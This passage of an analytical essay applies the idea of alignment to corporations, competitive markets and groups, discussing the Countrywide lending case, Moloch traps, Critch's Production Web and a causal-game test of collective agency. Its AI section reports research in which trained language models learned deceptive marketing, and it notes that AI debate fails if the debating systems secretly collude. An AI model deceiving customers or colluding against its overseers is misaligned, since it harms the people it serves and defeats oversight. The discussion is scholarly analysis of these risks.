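American courts have a simpler way to attribute states of mind to companies, the doctrine of *respondeat superior* (Latin for "let the master answer"). A company is liable for what an employee does within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The employee's knowledge and intent count as the company's, even if the employee is junior and has broken company policy. This usually requires at least one employee with the whole guilty state of mind, and a large organization may not have one.

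A federal appeals court addressed this problem in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). Federal law required banks to report cash transactions above $10,000. On 31 occasions a customer withdrew more than that by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for less than the limit, and the bank did not file the reports. The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew within the scope of their jobs, so if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement and a colleague knew another, the bank knew both. The appeals court upheld this "collective knowledge" instruction. It reasoned that companies divide knowledge of an operation into parts, and that these parts together make up what the company knows about it.

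Suppose one office at a lender has the fees charged on each loan and another has the borrowers' races, which federal law requires mortgage lenders to record. Under the collective knowledge doctrine, the lender knows both sets of facts. But it does not know that minority borrowers pay more until somebody combines the files and compares the fees. The safety committee's premise-based rule supplied a step like this. Without one, a firm could have all the evidence of discrimination in its files but nothing that functions as a belief about it. This matters for a functional account of agency like List's, because two files that nobody has compared cannot guide the firm's pricing.

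The doctrine has had a mixed reception. Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein argued in *The Mythology of Aggregate Corporate Knowledge* (1997) that the Bank of New England case is weak authority for it, because the case is better understood as an example of wilful blindness, in which people avoid learning what they suspect. In 2010 another federal appeals court refused to let the government use collective knowledge to prove that a contractor, Science Applications International Corporation, had knowingly submitted false claims. The court worried that the doctrine would punish a company even when no individual in it knew anything was wrong.

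Intent is even harder to combine across employees than knowledge. Two employees who each know half of a fact may together have all the information, but two innocent purposes do not combine into a guilty one. The court in the Bank of New England case, which did not claim otherwise, required proof of the bank's specific intent and allowed the jury to infer it from flagrant indifference to the reporting rules.

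The outcome of a different case against Countrywide depended on proof of intent. In 2013 a jury found the firm liable for fraud over poor-quality loans it had sold to the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and the judge imposed a penalty of about $1.27 billion on its owner. An appeals court reversed the judgment in 2016. It held that the evidence showed at most a deliberate breach of contract, because the government had not proved an intent to deceive when the contracts were made.

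Discrimination law offers a way to avoid the question of intent. A claim of disparate treatment requires a discriminatory purpose, whereas a claim of disparate impact concerns a practice that has worse effects on one group without adequate justification. *Lessons from Recent Settlements* (2020), by the consulting firm Charles River Associates, observes that the department's lending cases relied heavily on disparate impact, which treats unintentional differences as violations just as serious as intentional ones. The two kinds of claim correspond roughly to the motivational and behavioural readings of alignment. The department seems to mix them in its statements about Countrywide. It says that borrowers paid more "because of their race", but the mechanism it describes is unguided discretion. A statistical analysis can show that race predicts prices after accounting for credit without showing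 whether anybody had race in mind.

In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case about hiring preferences for veterans, the Supreme Court held that discriminatory purpose requires more than awareness of harm to a group. The decision-maker must act at least partly "because of" the harm, not merely "in spite of" it. If Countrywide knew about the disparity and accepted it for the sake of revenue, it acted in spite of the harm and so had no discriminatory purpose under this test.

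### A goal, a few people or a pay rule

If Countrywide had the goal of overcharging minority borrowers, its internal documents should show signs of it. A revenue forecast might assume higher markups in particular neighbourhoods, or managers might have rejected a cap on markups because minority borrowers would then pay less. We would also expect the firm to have found another way to overcharge these borrowers when one was blocked, for instance by raising fees after interest rates were limited. The public allegations include nothing of this kind.

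They do support the weaker claim that Countrywide may have wanted revenue and market share and given equal treatment very little weight. The best evidence for this would be that senior managers received a report of the disparity and declined to use an inexpensive remedy. The department alleged that Countrywide knew of the disparity and did not act, which is close to this. A firm that knows it is overcharging some customers and lets it continue is not trying to treat them equally. So Countrywide could be misaligned with these borrowers in the motivational sense without having discrimination as a goal.

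One could instead blame particular people. The California Attorney General sued Countrywide over false advertising, alleging that its chief executive, Angelo Mozilo, and its president, David Sambol, were active in daily operations and regularly communicated with employees at all levels. That would make it easier to trace the firm's policies to them, but the suit was not about racial discrimination, and the Justice Department's case named only companies as defendants. Blaming the two executives for the disparity would require evidence that they knew about it and could have ended it.

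The people responsible might also be prejudiced loan officers, which could be checked against the loan data. If a few hundred officers accounted for most of the gap, and each charged minority customers more than similar white customers, then dismissing them would largely solve the problem. If the gap were about the same in every branch and persisted through years of staff turnover, the cause would more likely be something the officers had in common, such as how they were paid.

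A gap can arise even if each officer treats all their customers the same. Suppose officer X adds $3,000 to every loan and officer Y adds $1,000. Each has 100 customers, but 80 of X's are minority borrowers and only 20 of Y's are.

| | Minority customers | White customers | Added to each loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer X | 80 | 20 | $3,000 |
| Officer Y | 20 | 80 | $1,000 |
| Average added charge | $2,600 | $1,400 | |

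Minority borrowers pay $1,200 more on average, the same difference as in Holder's example. X may charge more simply because customers in that area have fewer lenders to compare. If pay rises with the charge, officers in X's position have a reason to keep charging more, and the firm's staff will discover where borrowers are least likely to object. With respect to the racial gap, this is an agentless optimization process. The officers are agents, but their goal is to earn more, and nothing in the process represents the gap or aims at it.

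Evidence from other lenders gives this explanation some support. Perez's report to Congress describes a much smaller case against C&F Mortgage Corporation, which also gave employees wide discretion over markups without objective guidelines. African-American and Hispanic borrowers paid more there too, according to the department. When the NAACP sued Countrywide in July 2007, it accused 13 other lenders as well of steering black borrowers into costlier loans. If different companies with different staff produced the same pattern, the cause is less likely to be a goal peculiar to one firm. Competition may also have mattered, because a lender that paid brokers less risked losing them to a rival. Charles River Associates reports that federal rules on loan originators' pay, which took effect in April 2011, helped reduce the risk of discriminatory pricing but did not eliminate it. This is roughly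 what one would expect if pay was an important cause but not the only one.

These explanations may each be right about a different period. Discretion and pay could have produced the gap in 2004 without anybody noticing. Once managers learned of the gap, keeping the same rules was a decision by people with the authority to change them, and in French's terms it could be the company's decision. If the department was right about what Countrywide knew, the firm may have gone from neither aligned nor misaligned on equal pricing to misaligned, although its loan officers behaved as before. An individualist would say that the only change was that some managers learned of the gap and ignored it. A defender of group agency would have to show that new managers with the same information also ignored it because the firm's targets left them little room to do otherwise.

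### Aligned with whom

Whether Countrywide was misaligned also depends on whose interests we use as the standard. Many economists and lawyers think a firm's managers should serve its shareholders. By that standard, the markups may look like good alignment because they brought in revenue. But the Center for Responsible Lending, an advocacy group, argued that Countrywide's growth strategy cost shareholders billions of dollars and left the company close to failure, while the board let Mozilo make unreasonable personal gains.

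The firm was misaligned with its shareholders in 2005 if its managers took risks that shareholders would have rejected had they known what the managers knew. The losses alone do not prove this because, as Großmann argues, a verdict should depend on what one could have known at the time. In a related case, the US Securities and Exchange Commission charged Mozilo with misleading investors about the risks. In 2010 he agreed to settle for $67.5 million without admitting wrongdoing.

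Whether Countrywide was aligned with its customers depends largely on whether the standard is their preferences or their interests. Perez said many borrowers were thrilled to have a loan and had no idea they could have had a better one. Countrywide did well with these borrowers if alignment means that customers are pleased with what they get, but badly if it means serving their interests, since they would presumably have chosen a cheaper loan had they known they qualified.

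Equal treatment is yet another standard. If Countrywide had raised every white borrower's fees by $1,200, the gap in Holder's example would have disappeared without making any minority borrower better off. A regulator who measured only the gap would record an improvement, even though customers would have paid more in total.

The public has expressed some of its interests in law, including the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Housing Act, which the department accused Countrywide of violating. If the accusations were true, the firm's conduct was misaligned with these laws, even if nobody intended to discriminate. Perez added in the press release that Countrywide had contributed to the housing crisis and hurt entire communities. But the public also wanted lenders to serve minority neighbourhoods that many banks had neglected, and Countrywide did lend there. A lender that avoided those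 neighbourhoods would have produced no pricing gap there, but it would have failed their residents in another way. In the same year, the department accused banks in Detroit and St. Louis of avoiding minority neighbourhoods.

So Countrywide could have been aligned with shareholders' wish for revenue in 2005 and misaligned with borrowers and the law at the same time.

### Who should answer for the harm

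List defends holding groups responsible partly because it can close responsibility gaps, in which a harm is serious but individuals deserve far too little blame to account for it, as with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*. List and Pettit add that if only individuals could be responsible, people would have an incentive to organize themselves so that nobody was ever sufficiently at fault. Countrywide plausibly had a responsibility gap. A loan officer who added $1,200 to a few dozen loans, within company policy and without thinking about race, did something only mildly wrong. Thousands of such faults together hardly seem to account for overcharging more than 200,000 borrowers.

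Countrywide also seems to have met, or nearly met, List's conditions for responsibility. It could respond to a legal norm, as it did with the policy on spouses. It had access to the loan data, and it controlled how much discretion its staff had. It is least certain whether any person or system in the firm had combined the data before outsiders did. A firm that could easily have looked may still be negligent, but that is a different charge from knowingly accepting the disparity.

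In *Why Corporations Are Not Morally Responsible for Anything They Do* (1983), the business ethicist Manuel Velasquez argues that moral responsibility for an act belongs to whoever formed the intention and carried it out with their own body. A corporation's acts are always carried out by people, so those people are responsible, not the corporation. Velasquez also warns that if we are satisfied with blaming the corporation, we may stop looking for the wrongdoers inside it. On this view, a responsibility gap is no argument for corporate responsibility, because it may mean that investigators haven't looked hard enough or that a terrible outcome was nobody's fault.

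The requirement about bodies seems too strong, because it would make it hard to explain why someone who hires a killer is responsible for the murder. Velasquez could answer that the person who hires the killer at least forms the intention, and a realist would then have to show that a corporation can too. The warning about wrongdoers is more persuasive here. The settlement named no executives and required no loan officer to pay anything. Bank of America, and ultimately its shareholders, bore the cost, although the department acknowledged that its claims had nothing to do with the bank's own lending. Spiegel's objection that corporate penalties hurt innocent employees also applies to these shareholders.

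List does not intend group responsibility to replace individual responsibility, so a defender could say the department should have pursued both. Making the company pay also made sense even if it deserved no blame, because borrowers needed compensation and the business that had made the loans was a more sensible source than thousands of former employees and brokers. But the case for reforming a group through penalties was weak once Countrywide had stopped lending. C&F Mortgage, by contrast, was still in business. Its settlement was only $140,000, but it also had to adopt uniform pricing policies and phase out charging borrowers above the standard rate, which would protect later customers whoever its loan officers were.

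## Competition among firms as optimization without an agent

Countrywide's managers could have changed the firm's pay rules, even at the risk of losing brokers to a rival. When many firms together cause a harm, there may be nobody with that kind of power. Suppose ten firms draw water from the same river, and each can pay $3 million a year to filter its waste. A firm that doesn't filter causes $1 million of damage a year to each of the ten firms, including itself.

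| Other firms that skip | Cost to a firm that filters | Cost to a firm that skips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 7 | 5 |
| 9 | 12 | 10 |

A firm that skips filtering saves 3 and suffers 1 in extra damage, so it is 2 better off whatever the others do. If every firm skips, each loses 10, when each would have lost only 3 if all had filtered. The outcome is stable because a firm that went back to filtering alone would raise its cost from 10 to 12. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can do better by changing only their own choice.

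No firm wants the dirty river, and the ten firms have no procedure for adopting a goal together, so they are not a group agent by List's conditions. But the example so far is not an optimization process either, because each board only calculated its best choice and then had no reason to change it. An agentless optimization process would have to keep pushing toward pollution even if the boards were careless, confused or high-minded. Economists have long had an account of how competition could do this.

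### Survivors that seem to have aimed at profit

Economists usually assume that firms maximize profit. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that economists don't need this assumption. When the future is uncertain, each choice has a range of possible outcomes, so a firm can't simply pick the most profitable one. But profitable firms survive and unprofitable ones disappear, whatever the reasons for their choices.

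Alchian imagines travellers who leave Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where people will still be driving later, though no traveller planned anything. The survivors were lucky, though we might call them wise. If the petrol stations are moved to another road, the pattern of traffic changes without any driver changing course.

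The same reasoning applies to wages. Suppose wages rise and every business owner says in a survey that they have not adjusted their workforce. Firms that happen to use less labour now have lower costs and a better chance of surviving, so the average firm will use less labour over time even if every answer was true. A firm can also last a long time by chance, so its survival doesn't prove that it had foresight. Alchian illustrates this with a calculation from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair stops when both players have won the same number of tosses. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing.

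The same could happen to the river firms. Suppose each earns 11 a year before these costs, so that each makes 8 when all of them filter. One firm's filter breaks and nobody notices. Another firm's owner thinks filters are useless. Others copy these two because they report high profits. Alchian gives such imitation the role that heredity has in biology. Once nine firms have stopped filtering, the tenth has costs of 12 and loses 1 a year until it closes. A later visitor would find only firms that don't filter and might conclude that they all put profit first.

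Alchian's claim is weaker than the idea that competition turns firms into profit maximizers. To survive, a firm needs positive profits, not the highest possible ones, and it needs to be better than its actual competitors. Alchian writes that "even in a world of stupid men there would still be profits." Competition can select only among things that firms have tried. Alchian doesn't deny that firms have purposes, but argues that economists can predict what kinds of firms will survive without assuming them.

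Selection can even produce behaviour that a calculating firm would avoid. Suppose each firm that skips does 4 of damage to every firm, itself included, instead of 1. Skipping now saves a firm 3 and costs it 4, so a firm that aimed only at profit would filter. But all ten firms suffer the same damage, so a firm that skips out of carelessness ends up 3 better off than each firm that filters. If more profitable firms expand at the others' expense, skipping can spread even though each firm loses by it. This is some evidence that selection is not just a slower way of pursuing profit. An agent pursuing profit would stop skipping, but nothing in the selection process compares the outcome with a goal.

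### Moloch and the Production Web

The best-known name for such situations is "Moloch", which the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander took from a poem by Allen Ginsberg. Moloch is a god associated with child sacrifice. *Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014) describes "multipolar traps", in which competitors optimizing for one thing can get ahead by sacrificing something else they value. Those who refuse fall behind, and eventually everyone has made the sacrifice and nobody has gained on anyone else. Alexander offers Moloch as an ironic answer to the question of who perpetuates a system that everyone hates. In a passage that Moontower Meta's *Notes From Moloch* reproduces, he explains that imagining an agent behind the system makes it easier to see how unlike an agent the system is.

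Alexander also lists things that limit these traps, including spare resources, physical limits and coordination, and expects technology to weaken them. In the river example, a firm that earns 11 has enough to spare that it can keep filtering at a profit while seven others skip, and it breaks even when eight do. If it earned only 5, it would lose money once three others skipped.

Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that Alexander is too pessimistic, and that people who were 95% selfish instead of 100% might escape many of the traps. A little concern for others is more likely to be enough when the harm falls on many of them. Suppose a firm counts each dollar that another firm loses as 5 cents of its own. Skipping the filter gains it 2 and does 9 of damage to the others, which it counts as only 0.45, so it still skips. With a hundred firms on the river, the damage to the others would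 be 99, which it would count as almost 5, so it would filter. But concern changes only what the firm chooses. A firm that filters still earns 3 less than its rivals that skip, and if they can use the money to drive it out of business, its concern will no longer reduce the pollution.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) generalizes a related idea in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which describes processes that tend to play out the same way regardless of which agents carry out which steps. In his main example, the "Production Web", companies adopt software that automates management, and those that don't adopt it fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another and eventually use up resources that humans need to live, such as drinking water. The outcome stays the same when Critch changes the details so that engineers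 lose their jobs before managers, or banks automate themselves instead of being bypassed. He attributes this to competitive pressure, a control loop that keeps removing slower ways of producing things.

Critch deliberately does not call these processes agents. He offers a definition under which an agent could be a process that runs on several other agents and keeps going when someone interferes with one of them, but he advises against using it here because it would confuse more than it would help. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept, says that "agent-agnostic" refers to cases where roles and market structure explain more than the particular firms do.

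An agent-agnostic process is not necessarily agentless, however. Critch's introductory example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the rest continue and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. This happens because the walkers all want to reach the restaurant, whereas in the Production Web nobody has to want the outcome. The two processes are about equally robust, so we can't tell from robustness alone whether a group is pursuing a goal.

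One could also doubt that competition in the Production Web has to end badly. A firm whose software served its owners could automate as quickly as its rivals and then spend the proceeds on what its owners wanted, including clean water. Competition puts pressure on a value only if acting on it creates a disadvantage that rivals can avoid. In the river example, that disadvantage is the filter's cost of 3. Critch's story needs a similar disadvantage, perhaps the delay of keeping humans involved in decisions or the expense of protecting a resource that no single company owns.

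### Whose drive for profit is it?

In December 2017, two science fiction writers separately argued that the dangerous artificial minds people feared already existed as companies. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, Ted Chiang (2017) discusses Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and ends up covering the world in strawberry fields. Chiang thinks such an AI lacks insight, the ability to step back and ask whether what one is doing is a good idea, and that corporations lack it too. The people who run them have insight, but capitalism doesn't reward them for using it.

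Charles Stross, in *Dude, you broke the future!* (2018), calls corporations "very old, very slow AIs" and compares them to the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. He argues that a company, whatever it officially does, also has an implicit goal of generating revenue. The economist Brad DeLong, in *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies* (2025), applies a similar label to markets and bureaucracies as well as firms. This broader use makes it easy to lose track of whether the supposed AI is the firm or the competition around it.

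Stross gives two reasons why companies seek revenue. The first is that a company needs money to pursue its other goals, much as a mammal needs to breathe, which makes revenue a goal of the firm as a means to the others. The second is that companies that don't make money go bust or get absorbed by bigger ones. This explanation is close to Alchian's argument and doesn't require firms to have goals.

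The explanations make different predictions about firms with little competition. If the drive for profit comes only from competition, a firm without close rivals should pursue profit less hard, for instance by filtering its waste or letting its costs rise. If the firm itself aims at profit, it should use its freedom to make more money. Chiang's main examples are Google, Facebook and Amazon, which he describes as dominant to a profoundly anticompetitive degree. He notes that Facebook did not offer a paid version without advertisements, and concludes that it didn't want to. If he is right, rivals were not forcing Facebook to behave as it did, and the goal was more plausibly its own. The evidence isn't conclusive, because investors can also pressure a firm that has no serious competitors for its customers.

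Competition can also explain why a firm has a goal, and the goal is still the firm's own, just as an animal's hunger is its own even though natural selection explains it. A firm that has survived decades of competition may have budgets, bonuses and targets that all push it towards revenue, and these can work as motivational states in List's sense. A firm that acts before it has suffered any losses would be better evidence of a goal. Stross describes companies that spend money on lobbyists, and on bribes when they can get away with it, to obtain favourable laws. Lobbying against a rule before it passes requires foresight, which selection does not involve.

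### Why corporations are poor superintelligences

People who compare corporations with AI draw different conclusions. According to *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation?*, some say that corporations need much tighter control, while others say that corporations have made humanity far richer, so superintelligent AI should be fine too. Chiang argues that fears of superintelligent AI reflect its makers' own business habits and not a real threat. Alexander's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Slate Star Codex, 2018) accepts the comparison but denies that it shows the threat isn't real, just as nobody thinks that fusion power plants can't be built because they would resemble stars. Alexander agrees that corporations and AI systems can both pursue a target while ignoring what people value. For example, Facebook "knows", through the people who work there, that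 people enjoy meeting offline, but it has no incentive to use that knowledge.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects more of the comparison. In Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, he argues that corporations outperform individuals mainly on work that many people can do in parallel. Boeing can design a much better aircraft than any one of its engineers could. But if a company the size of Microsoft had tried to play Go in 2010, it would have played about as well as its best player. Corporations can't think faster than their employees or redesign their employees' brains, and they face governments and other companies of similar strength.

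Corporations are also not very good at pursuing their supposed goals. An executive may turn down a profitable plan for fear of going to prison, and few employees would do anything to keep their company alive. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* calls an agent instrumentally efficient if no human can think of a better strategy for achieving its goals. Corporations are not efficient in this sense. Share prices often rise when a company fires its chief executive, which suggests that many investors had recognized a mistake the company had been making for years.

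A commenter on the same page objects that this standard is too high to settle the question. An AI system can be dangerous without being better than humans at everything, and the commenter thinks asking how to align an organization is about as reasonable as asking how to align an AI. This seems right. People also make obvious mistakes and still have goals. Yudkowsky's argument gives good reasons to think that corporations are less dangerous and less single-minded than a superintelligence would be, but not to think that they aren't agents at all.

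If companies are often lazy or confused about profit, yet industries keep moving towards whatever is profitable, then some of that movement probably comes from selection among firms rather than from companies' own pursuit of profit. But selection must also be fairly weak, or it would have removed the companies that made obvious mistakes.

### Could the market itself be an agent?

*Why Subagents?*, by the AI researcher John Wentworth, approaches markets through coherence theorems, which researchers often cite to justify treating a system as an agent. Suppose somebody prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, and will pay a penny for each swap. A trader could take three pennies from them over three swaps and leave them with their original drink. The theorems imply, roughly, that a system either acts as if it were maximizing a utility function, a single scale that ranks every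 outcome, or can be exploited in a similar way.

Wentworth argues that financial markets in general don't have a utility function, even though they are very hard to exploit in this way. In his sense, a market could consist of a farmer and a miller, where whichever of them owns a horse won't sell it for anything the other can offer. The horse stays with its first owner, so the market doesn't rank one outcome above the other. It isn't indifferent between them either, because an indifferent chooser would swap for a penny, so its preferences are *incomplete*. Nobody can pump money out of this market, however, because the farmer and the miller make only trades that leave neither of them worse off.

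Wentworth concludes that a system can be inexploitable without maximizing a utility function, and suggests modelling it as a committee of subagents, each of which can veto a change. On this view, coherence gives us no reason to count a single trader as an agent but not the market.

The AI researcher Nate Soares, in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, agrees that being inexploitable is not enough for a system to have a utility function. The system must also not pass up free money. Suppose the farmer and the miller expect many standoffs, each over a change that would hurt one of them a little and help the other a lot. If both always use their vetoes, both miss out on gains they could get by agreeing in advance to let all the changes through. *Why Not Subagents?* discusses this counterargument, that contracts between the traders would make the market maximize a utility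 function.

Neither version makes the river firms an agent. Moving from ten skipped filters to ten working ones would save each firm 7, and no firm would veto it. The firms pass up this gain because they don't trade the damage they do to each other. Wentworth's argument therefore covers markets in which people can bargain over everything that matters to them, while traps like those Alexander describes arise where they can't. If the ten firms signed a contract to filter and set up an office to enforce it, they would fix the problem and become more like a group agent.

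Even a well-functioning market meets only some of List's conditions. Its prices can work like beliefs. Share prices are Arbital's main example of estimates whose direction of error nobody can reliably predict. Arbital also points out that market prices don't choose between strategies, and that nobody can get an asset market to design a nuclear reactor. A share price may represent how profitable a company is likely to be, but it is hard to find anything in the market that works like a desire for things to be a certain way.

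### AI agents that share a resource

Experiments with AI agents can help separate traps from simple mistakes, because researchers can rerun the same situation with different members. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024), five agents based on the same language model fished in a simulated lake that held up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents decided how much to catch and talked to each other, and the remaining fish then doubled, up to the 100-ton limit. The agents could catch 10 tons each, or 50 tons in total, every month indefinitely. If the stock fell below 5 tons, it collapsed.

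Most of the language models of the time destroyed the fishery, and even the best one sustained its resource for a full year in fewer than 54% of runs. Communication helped a great deal, as did prompting the agents to consider what would happen if everyone fished as they did. Piatti and colleagues concluded that most of the models failed because they couldn't work out the long-term effects of their actions on the group.

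This makes the lake a weaker example of a trap than it seems. Many of the fishing agents seem to have been making a mistake that better reasoning could correct. The river firms already understand their situation fully, and telling a selfish board what would happen if every firm skipped would not change its calculation. The lake also involved no selection, because agents that caught less did not go out of business.

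Better reasoning can also make outcomes worse. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang, Sachan and colleagues (2025) had language-model agents play a public goods game, in which everyone benefits from contributions but each player does better by letting others contribute. Agents could choose to join a group whose members could pay to punish or reward one another. Models trained to reason at length, such as OpenAI's o1 series, often cooperated less than some ordinary models. The river example would lead one to expect this, since a firm that calculates its own interest more accurately is more likely to skip the filter. These models are now old, so the results are better evidence about the structure of such games than about what current systems would do.

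*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou 2025) comes closer to Alchian's kind of selection. El and Zou trained language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. In the sales task, a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14% increase in deceptive marketing, even though the models were instructed to be truthful. Nobody set out to produce deception, but the training left the models with a tendency to deceive, which would presumably have lasted for a while if the competition had stopped. In such a case, competition explains the fault, but the fault is in the individual models, so we can retrain them as well as change the competition.

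### "Misaligned" or only "harmful"

On the behavioural reading of alignment, the river industry is misaligned with its own members' interests, because its conduct leaves them all worse off. Calling it misaligned adds little to calling it harmful. The word might suggest that the harm is systematic and will return after a single cleanup, but we can convey that by calling the industry an "agentless optimization process", which doesn't suggest a goal. On the motivational reading, the industry is neither aligned nor misaligned.

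Calling the firms misaligned suggests changing what they want. If a regulator replaced one board with people who cared deeply about the river, their firm would filter. This would save the other nine firms 1 each, but the firm's own costs would rise by 2 and it might not survive. Calling the competition harmful suggests changing the payoffs instead. Critch thinks it is valuable, and arguably necessary, both to give agents strong preferences against bad outcomes and to reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level.

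The fine needed to make firms filter also depends on whether their behavior results from choice or selection. Skipping the filter gains a firm only $2 million a year, so a yearly fine of $2.5 million would persuade ten calculating boards to filter. But the filter costs $3 million a year, so a firm that skipped it anyway would still be $500,000 a year better off than its rivals that filtered. If the more profitable firms take over the others' business, the fine has to be above $3 million.

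In 2017, Chiang's remedy was for companies to recognize the consequences of their behaviour. That could help with Facebook, if Facebook was free to act differently, but the river firms already recognize the consequences. His later view of the economy, as NAB Amplify summarizes it, suits them better because it describes a treadmill that people can leave only if they all agree to.

The river firms would have good reason to agree, since a fine that made everyone filter would cut each firm's cost from 10 to 3. Now suppose the waste harms only a town downstream. Each firm then saves 3 by not filtering, and the waste costs the firms nothing, so they are likely to oppose the fine, perhaps through the lobbying that Stross describes. If they form an association that commissions studies, funds candidates and tries a new tactic whenever one fails, the town is no longer dealing only with competition.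 The association could be a group agent with a goal of its own, and residents who heard it called "misaligned with the town", rather than just "harmful", would then know to expect resistance.

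## Simulated countries: measuring how far a group acts as one agent

An association of polluting firms might follow a single plan, or its members might share a name but lobby separately. Many real groups are somewhere in between, so it would help to measure how well a group can be described as one agent. Jørgensen and colleagues define what would make a single-agent model of a group accurate, then test such models on simulated countries whose citizens vote on pollution.

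### Agents in a causal model

The framework uses causal games, which are diagrams of variables, some of them decisions, with an arrow wherever one variable directly affects another. A second layer holds the rule behind each variable. The rule behind a decision is a strategy, while the rule behind any other variable is a fact about how the world works, such as how often an action succeeds. An experimenter can change one rule and see which others change in response.

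In this framework, a decision-maker is an agent if its strategy is always a rational response to some utility function. "Rational" usually means that the strategy gives the highest expected utility available in the circumstances. A thermostat that turns on the heater below 20°C would still do so if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room, whereas a person who wanted a warm room would soon leave it off. The thermostat's strategy is therefore not a rational response to wanting warmth.

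This definition counts even a stone as a rational agent. If a utility function ranks all outcomes as equally good, every strategy is a best response to it, so the stone can be described as an agent that is indifferent to everything. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that this description yields no false predictions, but no informative ones either. They call an agent non-trivial only if its strategy differs between at least two sets of circumstances. This excludes the stone and the thermostat, but something that changed its strategy haphazardly would still pass.

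A group is a collective agent when a simpler model, with one agent in place of several, faithfully represents the detailed model of its members. This requires one translation from the members' choices to the group's action, and another from changes in the members' situation to changes in the group's. Suppose a government taxes some of a country's citizens. One can work out how each citizen will vote and what policy results, or translate the tax into a change in the country's goals and work out what a single agent with those goals would do. The simpler model is faithful if both methods always give the same policy. This is a stricter test than predicting what usually happens, because the model must also correctly predict the effects of interventions.

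Members who share a goal can still fail this test. In one of the paper's examples, two agents each choose 0 or 1. Both receive 2 if both choose 1, both receive 1 if both choose 0, and otherwise they receive nothing. If each expects the other to choose 0, the best response is 0, and they may keep choosing it indefinitely. A single agent controlling both choices would always pick 1 and 1, so the single-agent model predicts this pair's behavior incorrectly. It predicts correctly if each agent chooses assuming that the other will adapt to its choice. Whether two agents with the same goal form a group agent can therefore depend on how they reason about each other.

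### A learner made of an actor and a critic

Reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards, often uses a system made up of an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward each action will bring. The actor's objective is to get a high estimate from the critic, and the critic's objective is to make accurate estimates, so neither has the objective of getting the reward itself.

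Suppose the actor can pull a left lever, which gives a reward 30% of the time, or a right lever, which gives one 70% of the time. An accurate critic rates the right lever higher, so the actor pulls it. If someone swaps the levers' odds, the critic's estimates change and the actor switches to the left. Together, the actor and critic do exactly what a single agent that wanted the reward would do. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, in a one-step version of this problem, the single-agent model is a faithful abstraction of the pair.

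A standard test on causal diagrams, designed for single agents, identifies the variables an agent has an incentive to influence. When the actor and the critic are treated as separate agents, the test shows that neither has an incentive to influence the state of the world that produces the reward. The whole system does have that incentive, but an analyst would find it only by applying the test to the system as a single agent.

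The proof assumes that the critic's estimates are already correct. The framework describes the result of learning, not the process, so it doesn't cover a period in which the estimates are wrong and the actor optimizes for them. During that period, the reward would be a poor predictor of what the system does.

The paper also shows that a group can't be a non-trivial agent if, roughly, three conditions hold. First, every member keeps the same strategy however the other strategies and the workings of the world change. Second, the group-level description preserves all the information on which the members act. Third, every group-level change in that description corresponds to some possible change among the members. A building full of ordinary thermostats meets these conditions, so it is no more an agent than each thermostat is.

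Jørgensen and colleagues hope such results could support AI debate, a safety method that has two AI systems argue against each other and fails if they secretly cooperate. Applying the result to language models requires care. A trained model arguably has a fixed strategy, since it responds to the same text with the same probabilities. But when the world changes, the text it reads may change too. If the group-level description leaves out what the models read, the result no longer applies, and a team of models with fixed strategies may look like an agent that adapts.

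### Five countries vote on pollution

The simulation has five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country sets a pollution level *q*, and *Q* is the total for all countries. The single-agent model gives each country this utility function:

*U* = *Aq* − *Bq*² − *DQ*²

*A* is how much the country gains from the polluting activity, *B* reflects local costs that rise faster and faster, and *D* reflects the harm that world pollution does to the country. Each citizen has a utility function of the same form, with their own values of *A*, *B* and *D*.

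A country does best where a little more pollution would bring as much cost as benefit. One more unit of *q* also adds one unit to *Q*, so this point is where *A* = 2*Bq* + 2*DQ*. Dividing by 2*B* gives the country's best level:

*q* = ½(*A*/*B*) − (*D*/*B*)*Q*

Adding up these levels for all countries and solving for *Q* gives the total at which no country wants to change its own level:

*Q* = ½ × (sum of *A*/*B*) ÷ (1 + sum of *D*/*B*)

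Two countries, North and South, each have *A*/*B* = 4 and *D*/*B* = 0.5. These ratios sum to 8 and 1, so total pollution is 4 ÷ 2 = 2, and each country emits 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 1. If a tax lowers North's *A*/*B* to 2, the total falls to 1.5, with North at 0.25 and South at 1.25. South pollutes more because North pollutes less, although nobody in South paid the tax. A model that treats countries as agents can predict such reactions without including individual citizens.

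Jørgensen and colleagues compared three voting rules. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, citizens report their preferences, payments give them an incentive to be honest, and the country chooses the level with the highest total utility for its citizens. Under median voting, the country adopts the middle one of the levels its citizens want. Under the random dictator rule, a randomly chosen citizen decides alone.

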